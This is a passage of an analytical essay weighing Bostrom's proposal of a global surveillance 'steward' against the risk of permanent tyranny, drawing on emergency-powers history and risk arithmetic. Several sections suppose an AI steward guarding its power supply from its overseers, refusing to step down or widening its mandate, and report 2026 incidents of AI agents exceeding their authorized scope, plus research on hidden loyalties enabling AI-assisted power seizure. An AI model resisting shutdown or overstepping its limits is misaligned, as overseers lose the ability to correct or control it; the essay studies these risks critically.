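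A steward could be designed to accept amendments to its goals, but it would then have to distinguish a genuine decision by humanity from a plot to take control of it. If it accepted any change that three quarters of voters approved, whoever controlled the information voters received could rewrite its goals. A steward that monitored all communication would itself be in the best position to control that information.

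### Federations and other ways out

One reply is that many people already can't leave the state they live in. The United Nations estimates that about 304 million people, fewer than 4 per cent of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. In 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss refugees from Nazi Germany, most of them Jewish, and almost all refused to admit many more. A comparison between a global steward and today's world therefore can't assume that everyone is now able to leave a bad government.

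But the few who do leave also help those who stay. They publish what their government would censor, they press other states to act, and their departure embarrasses their rulers. Even people who can never leave North Korea may learn that the South is freer and richer. Under a world steward, everybody would be as trapped as the most unfortunate people are now, with no other country to compare with their own.

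Advocates can also propose internal exit. If the steward left most laws to its provinces, people could move to a province they liked better, and provinces would have to compete for residents. This would protect people from a bad provincial government, but not from the steward, whose own rules would apply everywhere.

American slavery illustrates the difference. People who escaped from the South could live in a free state, but the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it much easier for slaveholders to recapture them there. Thousands moved on to Canada, where American law did not apply.

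A stronger federal structure would give the provinces powers that the steward could not override. The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes dividing final authority, so that world bodies have the last word on some questions and states on others. Deudney's system of mutual restraint would have no superior. Under Pogge's arrangement, someone still has to decide which questions belong to which level. If the steward decides, it sets the limits of its own power, and if a human court decides, the judges must understand the steward well enough to know when it has exceeded those limits.

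Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that people would lack this understanding. He assesses a superintelligent authority with limited powers on six conditions, including accountability, freedom from domination and people's ability to correct it, and finds structural failures on four. Better design might fix two of them, which concern limits on the authority's scope and its resilience as an institution.

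The other two failures are harder. The authority couldn't justify its decisions to citizens who couldn't follow its reasoning. Citizens would also remain under its domination even if it always treated them well. Rost takes this idea of domination from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, whether or not that person uses it.

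Rost also finds that the safeguards would weaken together, because each relies on people's ability to oversee the authority. If three safeguards each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a thousand. If they all depended on the same overseers, who had a 10 per cent chance of being fooled, all three could fail one time in ten.

Kant thought that even "a race of devils" could run a good state if they were intelligent, because a well-made constitution sets selfish interests against one another. Several AI stewards, built separately and answerable to different governments, could check one another in the same way. This would help most if they had different flaws and couldn't collude. But they would either have to agree before acting against a threat or let any one of them act alone. Agreement could be too slow to stop an attack, and letting any of them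 act alone would give each one the power that having several stewards was supposed to divide.

A time limit on the steward's rule would let everyone leave it at the same time, but only if people kept some means of enforcing the limit, such as physical control of the steward's power supply. Anyone who wanted to use a devastating weapon could first seize that control and shut the steward down, so the steward would have good reason to guard its power supply from the people who were meant to control it.

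## Emergency powers and whether a mandate stays limited

If people could not be sure they could remove a steward, they would have to rely on its mandate staying limited. On paper, the mandate Bostrom's argument supports covers only acts that nearly everyone condemns and the most serious disputes between states.

Two parts of this mandate are wider than they look. The authority would also regulate "potential black-ball technologies", which could include a great deal of research because nobody can be sure of recognizing a black ball in advance. The police would suppress what nearly everybody condemns, which has often included harmless things. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 98 per cent of Nigerians said that society should not accept homosexuality. Bostrom adds that those who hold power should share the condemnation, but this protects a minority only if it has allies in power.

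Bostrom describes a capacity that would be useful, without drafting a legal limit on its use. A system that can stop a plotter within minutes can stop a demonstrator just as quickly, and only rules and the people who enforce them would prevent that. The worry is mission creep, in which a power or tool grows beyond the purpose it was granted for.

### Temporary dictators

In a grave crisis, a consul of the Roman Republic could, on the Senate's advice, name a dictator, who held almost unlimited authority for at most six months and whose task was to defend the constitution, not change it. Rost gives the classic example of Cincinnatus, who took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the threat in sixteen days and resigned. The arrangement worked for about three centuries. Then Sulla marched on Rome and became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

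Rost credits the earlier success to social and political constraints as well as the law. A dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. Sulla and Caesar had armies that were loyal to them personally, so the Senate could no longer punish them.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, distinguished two kinds of dictator in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissarial dictator suspends the constitution to save it and then hands power back, while a sovereign dictator uses the crisis to replace the constitution. Both may begin with the same decrees, so citizens may not know which kind of dictator they have until the crisis is over. Schmitt wrote a year later that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. If he was right, a steward that decided what counted as a catastrophic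 threat would be sovereign whatever its charter said.

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow during crises and then shrink, but not all the way back. He called this the ratchet effect. American federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of the economy in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944, and fell to about 11 per cent by 1948. Most of the growth disappeared, but some wartime tools remained, such as the 1943 requirement that employers deduct income tax from wages. The powers kept after each crisis can add up. If a steward's powers doubled in each crisis and it then gave back half of the increase, five crises would leave it with more than seven times its original powers.

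The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule worry much less. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they argued that judges and legislators lack the information and speed to second-guess the executive in an emergency and should mostly defer to it. They also doubted that there is a general ratchet, since Americans' civil liberties have grown over the long run despite several wars. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they added that elections and public opinion restrain presidents better than law does.

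Their point about speed applies even more strongly to a steward facing an attack that takes minutes. But their safeguard doesn't carry over, because a president has to face voters and rivals who can speak freely, while an AI steward might face no election and would know who was organizing against it.

Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020), in *The Bound Executive*, drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic. They concluded that for many crises emergency government should be "Madisonian, not Schmittian", with the branches of government continuing to check one another. They think these checks matter most when nobody knows the best response and when societies may reasonably differ over how much liberty to give up for protection. An unforeseen invention would probably create that kind of crisis.

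### What has happened under states of emergency

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They measured erosion with country experts' ratings, which showed 54 cases of substantial decline or collapse, and allowed for influences such as economic development and inequality (*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, Good Authority, 2019). If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would raise that to 3.5 per cent.

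The estimate isn't very firm. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, had put the increase at 59 per cent for the same number of democracies and the same years. They compared an emergency to a fever, which can be both a symptom of illness and a cause of further harm. A leader who already wants to weaken parliament has more reason to declare an emergency. In Turkey, President Erdoğan had been accumulating power for years before the failed coup of 2016. Under the state of emergency that followed, his government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs.

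*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism is most likely to harm democracy by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding politics, rather than through emergency powers themselves. This offers little reassurance about a steward, which would need a very large security apparatus from the start.

Some loss of freedom might still be worthwhile if emergency powers saved lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tested whether they do, using data on natural disasters, which governments do not cause, in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. They scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and on what powers it gained by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press.

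Researchers found that, among disasters affecting similar numbers of people, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. By their main estimate, a typical difference in these powers between countries (one standard deviation) was associated with about 16 per cent more deaths. They had expected the opposite, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

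However, they found no clear difference between governments that had declared an emergency and those that had not, which would be odd if the extra powers caused the harm. Countries with permissive constitutions may be worse governed in ways the study did not measure. The result is better evidence against the claim that extra powers save lives than for the claim that they cost lives.

Governments also break the rules they have. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and identified 115 as unlawful, because the government had declared the emergency improperly, violated the constitution during it or kept it going too long. Autocracies were the worse offenders. During Covid-19, however, *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies and in countries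 with a stronger rule of law, perhaps because the latter had stricter rules to break. Either way, good institutions did not keep governments within the law when the threat was frightening and unfamiliar.

### Emergencies that outlast their causes

National emergencies in the United States often continue long after their original expiry date. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, one of them from 1933, according to the journalist Becky Little. Congress then passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended those four and made new ones lapse after a year unless the president renewed them. Presidents have renewed many of them year after year. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists nine declared by 14 September 2001 that were still in force in June 2026, the oldest from the Iran hostage crisis of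 1979. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the total at 48.

*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains why Congress rarely ends a declared emergency. A 1976 law let both houses end an emergency without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made this unconstitutional. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to overcome a veto. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* adds that no law defines an emergency and declaring one can give the president about 150 legal powers.

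Seven of the nine old emergencies are less alarming than they sound, because they rest on a law about international economic powers and mainly freeze foreign property or control exports. More recent ones reach further into domestic policy. By Diamond's count, President Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside that law in the first year of his second term as any recent predecessor did in four or eight years. The count is rough, because it includes every order or proclamation containing the word "emergency". Diamond's best example is the energy emergency of January 2025, when officials used a supposed shortage to stop coal plants from closing while the same government obstructed wind farms.

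### Tools that found new uses

Soon after the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 a secret court accepted that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant, because investigators could not know in advance which ones they would need. The National Security Agency collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The court heard only the government's side and renewed its approval about every 90 days.

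The public learned about the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents. An official oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorize the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection. Under the narrower rules that replaced it, the agency still collected more than 500 million records in 2017 from orders covering about 40 targets. The agency later abandoned the narrower programme, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020.

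A steward would have the same excuse, because it would be looking for unidentified plotters and anything might turn out to be relevant.

In 2020 Singapore's government introduced TraceTogether, an app and token that recorded who had been near whom, and said it would use the data only to trace Covid-19 infections. Months later, in January 2021, a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data under the ordinary criminal code, and they had already done so in a murder case. Police access required no change to the programme because the law predated it. After public anger, parliament limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime. The government shut the system down in 2023 and deleted almost all the data.

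The UN Security Council is the closest thing to a global authority with a security mandate. In 1999 it ordered sanctions against the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, and it later extended them to anyone it linked to Al-Qaeda, in any country. In October 2001 it added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to the sanctions list, and the European Union froze his assets. He had no hearing and did not see the evidence.

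In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi because the freeze violated his right to defend himself, and held that a UN order did not excuse the violation. The Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review such cases and removed him from its list in 2012. His remedy came from a court that the Council did not control, and such a court might not exist under a steward with authority over every state.

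### Powers that ended or stayed narrow

These cases may make emergency powers seem to last more often than they do, because a power that quietly lapses attracts little attention. Britain introduced identity cards as a wartime measure in 1939. Thirty-nine government bodies were using the records by 1950, and the police routinely asked to see the cards. In 1951 a court upheld the conviction of Clarence Willcock, a motorist who had refused to show his, but criticized the police for using a wartime law in this way. The government abolished the cards in 1952 and ended food rationing in 1954. The United States had ended most wartime price controls by the end of 1946.

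People saw these wartime controls every day and disliked them, the war had a definite end, and voters could punish a party that kept the controls afterward. A steward's cameras might be just as visible and unpopular, but the danger that justified them would have no end date.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a better example for supporters of a steward, because its mandate is international and permanent. It began work in 1997 and has 193 member states. By 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapon stockpile that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. It has not moved into policing other weapons or ordinary crime. Its largest extension still concerned chemical weapons. In 2018 members voted openly, 82 to 24, to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks.

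But the chemical weapons inspectorate is also weak, with about 500 staff and no police or army. Members can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member state, but none ever has. Syria joined in 2013 and went on to use chemical weapons. Governments may tolerate the inspectorate's permanent mandate because it can't force them to do much. A steward that weak couldn't protect people from a weapon that could kill billions.

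### The politics of extinction

Some critics think that talk of human extinction invites excessive power. Scholars of international relations use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Human extinction is the largest threat that anyone can invoke in this way.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the study of existential risk depends too heavily on the moral assumptions of a small group, and that the field's arguments could be used to justify dangerous measures, including the surveillance Bostrom describes. They want the public to have more say over which risks to take. Bostrom does not recommend such surveillance for today's world, but he published his paper in a policy journal with a list of policy implications at the top, and others can use his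 argument without his disclaimers.

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry warned in *Existential Security* (2023) that treating humanity's survival as a security problem could extend the power of the states and institutions that already dominate world politics, some of which helped create the dangers.

The critique concerns how people might use a claim, but a claim that is useful to the powerful can also be true. If somebody discovered an easy way to make nuclear weapons, calling it a threat to survival would be accurate. Emergency language also doesn't always lead to exceptional powers. The climate emergency that Britain's House of Commons declared in 2019 gave ministers no new authority. The critics' concern seems strongest where the claimed threat is secret or hypothetical, as in many of Bostrom's scenarios, because the public then has no way to check it.

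### A superintelligence with a limited mandate

Rost considers a superintelligent authority whose limits are about as good as a constitution could make them. It deals only with specified problems. Human institutions keep every other power, can suspend or dissolve the authority, and must periodically renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

He still expects its scope to grow in several ways. Legislatures could vote to give it more work because it performed well. In a crisis, it could act beyond its mandate, and people would approve afterwards because the action had worked. The boundaries of its task would also be vague, since an AI told to prevent war could find good reasons to regulate trade or schools. None of this requires superintelligence. The phone records programme grew because its boundaries were vague, and the use of Britain's identity cards expanded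 because other departments found them useful.

A superintelligence would make the pressure harder to resist. The usual reason for moving a task to a higher authority is that lower ones can't do it well enough, and Rost points out that this would be true of almost every task if the higher authority were a superintelligence. He compares this with the safeguard in the European Union, where national parliaments holding a third of the votes can object that a proposed law should be left to member states. Twelve parliaments used it in 2012 against a proposal about the right to strike. The European Commission could have gone ahead, but it withdrew the proposal, saying that it lacked political support.

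Rost's remedies are constitutions that make it hard to delegate more powers, crisis rules that governments agree on in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes over boundaries. All three would have to work at the same time, against an authority that could show that a wider mandate would be beneficial.

His analysis concerns an extreme case, and people can sometimes limit a tool's authority even when its judgment is supposed to be better than theirs. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult software that predicted whether offenders would commit further crimes, but not to let it determine a sentence. Rost notes that such limits are easier to keep when judges can still make up their own minds.

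During 2026, leading developers reported that AI agents much less capable than a steward had exceeded their authorized scope, in some cases by reaching computer systems unrelated to their assigned tasks. These incidents show that developers can't yet rely on an agent to stay within the limits they set, though they don't show how a superintelligence would behave. The developers could pause the work while they improved their controls, but pausing a steward would leave everybody unprotected.

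### Sunset clauses, split keys and outside review

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, so much depends on who that is.

| Emergency power | Who starts it | Who can extend it | Longest period at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | A consul, who names the dictator | Nobody | Six months |
| US national emergency | The president | The president | One year |
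| South African state of emergency | The president, under an act of parliament | The National Assembly, by a majority the first time and by 60 per cent after that | 21 days, then three months |

South Africa's rule makes an emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts, whereas the American rule lets the person who holds the powers keep them. But during Covid-19, instead of using its emergency provision, South Africa's government declared a "state of disaster" under a different law that let a minister extend it month by month, and kept it in place for two years. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a comparable evasion in India, where a long series of presidential orders amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

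Bjørnskov, in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when the rules make it easier to do so, but found no such effect after political turmoil.

Legislators who still feared an engineered pathogen on the renewal date would probably renew the mandate of even a steward they disliked. Sunset clauses would work better on individual powers, so that the authority to search homes, for example, could lapse while the screening of DNA orders continued.

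Splitting a surveillance system's key among several people protects against a few bad keyholders, but only if they go wrong independently. If a terrorist destroyed a city, all five keyholders in the earlier example would be frightened at once. If each then had a 60 per cent chance of approving a forbidden search, there would be a 68 per cent chance that at least three would approve it, which is enough to unlock the recordings. Keyholders from rival countries might be less likely to panic together.

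Adding more keyholders could also backfire. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because governments that expected a refusal went ahead anyway. Keys control only who can use a system under its present rules, so they can't stop a legislature from adding to the list of offences the police may look for.

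Outside review did the most good in these cases, though slowly. Courts helped to end the phone records programme after about nine years and took seven to rule for Kadi. They were quicker with President Trump's emergency tariffs, which the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026, about a year after the first was imposed. The reviewers in these cases heard both sides and published their reasons, whereas the secret court that approved the phone records programme did neither. Even if a steward's reviewers could follow its reasoning, they would need a way to enforce their rulings against a body that controlled the police.

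A mandate is more dependably limited when the institution lacks the means to exceed it. Chemical weapons inspectors can't read people's messages, and software that screens DNA orders processes only those orders. Anyone who wanted to misuse either for general surveillance would first have to build a new system, which takes time and is hard to hide. A steward couldn't be limited in this way, because its task would require it to watch almost everything.

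## Weighing catastrophe against permanent misrule

Premise 6 holds that a steward's dangers are smaller than the danger it removes. To judge this, we have to compare the risk that a steward becomes a tyrant with the risk that new weapons kill billions, since showing that either could happen isn't enough. Nobody knows the right numbers for these risks, but a simple calculation can show which of them matter most.

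### A break-even test

Suppose, for illustration, that the world has the same small chance of devastation every year, and that a steward would cut that chance by 90 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent a year, the steward reduces the risk over a century from 63.4 per cent to 9.5 per cent, or by 53.9 percentage points. If it is 0.1 per cent a year, the risk falls from 9.5 per cent to 1.0 per cent, or by 8.5 points.

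The steward could also become a tyranny that nobody can remove. If such a tyranny would be as bad as devastation, the steward is worth having only if its chance of becoming one is below 54 per cent in the first case and 8.5 per cent in the second. If tyranny would be *k* times as bad as devastation, both limits are divided by *k*.

| Yearly risk without a steward | Century's risk without one | Century's risk with one | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny, if it is as bad as devastation | If it is 10 times as bad | If it is 100 times as bad |
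|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 10% | 54% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1% | 8.5% | 0.85% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.009% |

Someone who believes the numbers at the top left could accept a steward that was more likely than not to become a tyrant. Someone who puts the yearly risk of devastation at 0.1 per cent and thinks tyranny would be ten times as bad would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that the steward wouldn't become a tyrant.

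The table overstates the case for a steward in two ways. It compares the steward with doing nothing, although governments could use the patchwork of smaller measures instead. If the patchwork removed 60 per cent of the yearly risk, the steward's advantage over it would be only about 24 points in the first case and 3 in the second. The table also assumes that creating a steward is safe. A 10 per cent chance of starting a devastating war in the attempt would more than cancel the 8.5-point gain. On the other hand, the table omits the smaller wars that a good steward might also prevent.

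### How bad is a tyranny that lasts?

The comparison depends heavily on how long the tyranny lasts. An event at Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation would kill about 1.2 billion people, and if each lost 40 years of life, the total loss would be 48 billion years. If a world tyranny made the lives of 8 billion people a fifth less worth living, the harm each year would be equivalent to losing 1.6 billion years of life, and it would match the devastation after 30 years. It would be ten times as bad after 300 years and a hundred times as bad after 3,000.

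The one-fifth figure is invented, and the sum leaves out the grief and poverty of the catastrophe's survivors and mass killing by the tyrant. A steward that governed well in most respects would do people much less harm, even if they could never remove it. But unless the yearly harm is tiny, a regime that lasts for thousands of years will do more total harm than almost any disaster that people recover from.

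The comparison is different for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. If those people have about 40 years left on average, the tyranny would harm them about 1.3 times as much as the devastation would, however long it continued after their deaths. For someone with this view, the column that treats the two as equally bad is about right.

### Can a devastated world recover?

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well short of human extinction, which makes premise 1 easier to defend. It also makes premise 6 harder to defend, because a world that has lost 15 per cent of its people may recover.

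History gives some reason to expect recovery. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years, and the population took roughly two centuries to recover, but European civilization continued. After 1945, output in Western Europe and Japan passed its pre-war level within about ten years. These postwar recoveries are imperfect guides because the United States, which was largely undamaged, helped to rebuild both, and after a worldwide disaster there might be no country able to do the same. Bostrom notes that a halving of world output would be larger than any fall on record.

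The best reply is that recovery might bring the danger back, as it could in the easy nukes scenario, and people might lose the cities they had rebuilt.

Even then, each recovery would let people try again to find a defence or a better way to govern themselves, which the subjects of a permanent tyranny could not do. If each attempt had a 30 per cent chance of success, people would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding within five attempts, provided that no disaster wiped them out first.

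In the stricter version of the hypothesis, the disaster is extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. That would be at least as hard to undo as tyranny, but it is less likely than a disaster that meets the lower threshold. If one devastating event in ten were permanent and we counted only permanent losses, the steward's benefit would be a tenth as large, and the limits in the "10 times as bad" column would apply. An advocate of a steward can't combine the probability of reaching the lower threshold with the seriousness of extinction.

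### Caplan's odds

Few published estimates exist of the chance of permanent world tyranny. In his chapter on totalitarianism for Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one.

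These figures imply that Caplan gave the world at most a one in five chance of becoming a single country in that time, because any higher chance would push the total above 5 per cent through this route alone.

Caplan reasons from how totalitarian regimes have ended. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good and new leaders were no longer willing to accept the sacrifices that totalitarian rule required. He thinks they lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this by cutting itself off, but it would then stagnate and fall behind its rivals. A world government could stagnate safely, since it would have no rivals and its officials would have no freer country to compare it with.

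He expects better surveillance to do little to prolong such regimes, because the main threat to them is the secret sceptic who rises within the ruling party. He worries more about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as drugs that let a leader live indefinitely or brain scans that find sceptics. An AI steward that never needed a successor would also solve that problem, so his 25 per cent estimate may be too low in that case.

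Caplan's odds cover 1,000 years, so we can run the break-even test over the same period. A yearly risk of devastation of 0.1 per cent adds up to 63 per cent over that time, and a steward that cut the yearly risk by 90 per cent would again save about 54 points. Caplan's odds of tyranny are 20 points higher for a world with only one country than they are overall, so the steward passes if tyranny is less than about 2.7 times as bad as devastation. Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. If so, it would surely be more than 2.7 times as bad as a disaster people could recover from, and the steward would fail. At a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent, the steward saves only 8.5 points and fails even if tyranny and devastation are equally bad.

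He admits that his figures are guesses. They also cover any kind of world government, including a federation that grew slowly out of trade agreements. A steward with a narrow mandate might be safer, or it might be more dangerous because of its police powers. The 20 points may also overstate the risk that unification itself adds, since a world that ended up with one country might be prone to tyranny for other reasons.

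Caplan accepts that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks people overestimate the risk of doom. He thinks that "moderation and inaction are underrated", and points out that many countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich gradually, while some that waged "total war" on it starved. This is a good warning about crusades, but gradual growth took decades, and people might not have decades after a discovery like easy nukes. The campaign against smallpox also showed that determined action can succeed without a totalitarian government.

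### How much risk would a steward remove?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to the working paper that preceded Bostrom's article, was sceptical about both sides of the comparison. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or hacking, though many people in the technology industry were saying so. He later added a comment by Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality through history. Sandberg found that the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and he saw no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

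A reader objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. A flat trend also offers little reassurance about a sudden discovery, which is what Bostrom fears, but it is a reason not to assume that the yearly risk must already be high.

Hanson also cites the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law". He doubts that people can reliably weigh extreme, unlikely scenarios that call for more governance against those that call for less. That is a fair criticism of the table above, where changing one guess by a factor of ten can reverse the answer. He thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gives the policy world's response to fears about nanotechnology as an example. He would therefore prioritize improving how institutions govern, so that people could get more of the benefits of governance with fewer of the harms.

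Tabarrok disputes the assumption that a steward would remove 90 per cent of the risk. Most governments could put a price on carbon emissions, but few have a national carbon tax, and many subsidize fossil fuels. These subsidies benefit a small, organized group and cost each taxpayer little. Tabarrok expects a world government to do worse, because it could spread the cost of a favour over billions more people. It would also want better weapons than anyone else had, so it might look for black balls itself while preventing others from developing antidotes.

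A commenter replied that Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" for an *effective* authority and never says that a real one would adopt it. The commenter is right about Bostrom, but premise 6 is true only if real stewards use their powers well. If a steward removed only half of the yearly risk, its benefit over a century would fall from 54 percentage points to 24 in the first case, and from 8.5 to 4.6 in the second.

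Another commenter thought that a state with very powerful AI would have no reason to execute dissenters or blame scapegoats, since nobody could threaten it. Tabarrok answered that Bostrom's paper does not assume such an AI, and that an AI serving a powerful state would not necessarily serve everyone else.

A steward that became a tyrant might also protect people less well. Caplan notes that officials in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But he adds that such regimes can be very effective against dangers they take seriously. Stalin's government built nuclear weapons very quickly once it made them its priority. An AI that watched for threats wouldn't be afraid to report them, so fear of reporting bad news would mainly be a problem for a human steward.

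### Tyranny that might come anyway

The break-even test attributes all risk of tyranny after the steward's creation to the steward. Some of that risk would exist without one, so a fair comparison counts only the increase.

Bostrom suggested in correspondence with Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's arrangements do. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lay in what it became once there was no outside world. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom also suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would prevent the leading country from keeping its monopoly for long enough.

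AI researchers have since taken the danger more seriously. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Earlier coups needed willing soldiers and officials, but AI could do their work. The researchers worry that leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally, that developers could give a system hidden loyalties, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. One reader added that anyone who used AI this way would have to trust it with the job, which would also make it easy for the AI to take power itself.

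If the researchers are right, the risk of tyranny without a steward may be well above Caplan's estimate. That helps the case for a steward if having one would make such a seizure of power harder. But whoever captured a steward would gain control of the whole world at once. The researchers propose much smaller remedies, such as outside audits for hidden loyalties and access for several institutions instead of one.

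Bostrom's reply that a careful surveillance project might pre-empt a riskier one begun in a crisis rests on the same logic. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a crisis leads to a hasty project, and a 40 per cent chance that such a project becomes a tyranny. The risk of tyranny is then 12 per cent. If a careful project carried an 8 per cent risk and always prevented the hasty one, building it would reduce the danger. If it prevented the hasty one only half the time, the total risk would be about 14 per cent, which is higher than if nothing had been built.

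The reply therefore depends on the careful project surviving the crisis intact, but a frightened government might take it over. People could also prepare for a crisis without giving anyone a working surveillance system, such as by agreeing in advance which emergency powers a government may use and when those powers end.

### Waiting, and steps that people can undo

When nobody can estimate two risks well, it makes sense to ask which mistake people could correct. Governments that wait too long to create a steward can still create one if they survive, but people who create a bad one may never get rid of it. This favours waiting if the danger is devastation that people could recover from, but not if it is extinction, which is also irreversible.

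Waiting also gives up protection against devastation. A ten-year delay loses about 8.6 percentage points of protection if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and about 0.9 if it is 0.1 per cent. Suppose ten years of research could reduce a steward's chance of becoming a permanent tyranny from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If tyranny is only as bad as devastation, this nine-point reduction barely outweighs the lost protection at the higher yearly risk, but is about ten times as large as the loss at the lower one. If tyranny is ten times as bad, waiting is clearly better in both cases.

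This assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the years, which would be wrong if a sudden discovery left little time to act. Bostrom notes that agreements between states can take decades, and that one country may change its mind by the time another is ready to join. These delays are a good reason to start negotiations early, but not to hand over power early.

Governments can start with steps that are easy to reverse. A country that regrets a rule on screening DNA orders can repeal it, and members that distrust an inspectorate can stop funding it. Cameras in every home would be much harder to remove, even if nobody had switched them on. A useful test is whether people could end a measure without the consent of whoever runs it. A steward's promise to step down would fail this test because the steward could refuse to keep it.

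The commenter who objected to Tabarrok's reading of "trivial" also argued that the danger may be unusually high for a period and then subside, so unusually strong surveillance of particular activities might be justified until it does. Tabarrok replied that this works only if people have a reliable way to take back the surveillance powers, and that Bostrom doesn't describe one.

Being able to remove a steward might be worth a good deal of lost protection. Suppose an irremovable steward blocks 90 per cent of the yearly risk and has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a tyrant. A removable one blocks only 70 per cent, because attackers may sometimes switch it off, but people can remove it nine times out of ten if it goes wrong, which leaves a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If tyranny is as bad as devastation, the two are about equally good at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, with net benefits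 of about 34 and 35 points. At 0.1 per cent, the irremovable steward does a net harm of about 11 points, while the removable one still has a net benefit of almost 5. The worse tyranny is compared with devastation, the stronger the case for the removable one, but nobody has yet shown how to let a steward's subjects switch it off while usually preventing its enemies from doing so.
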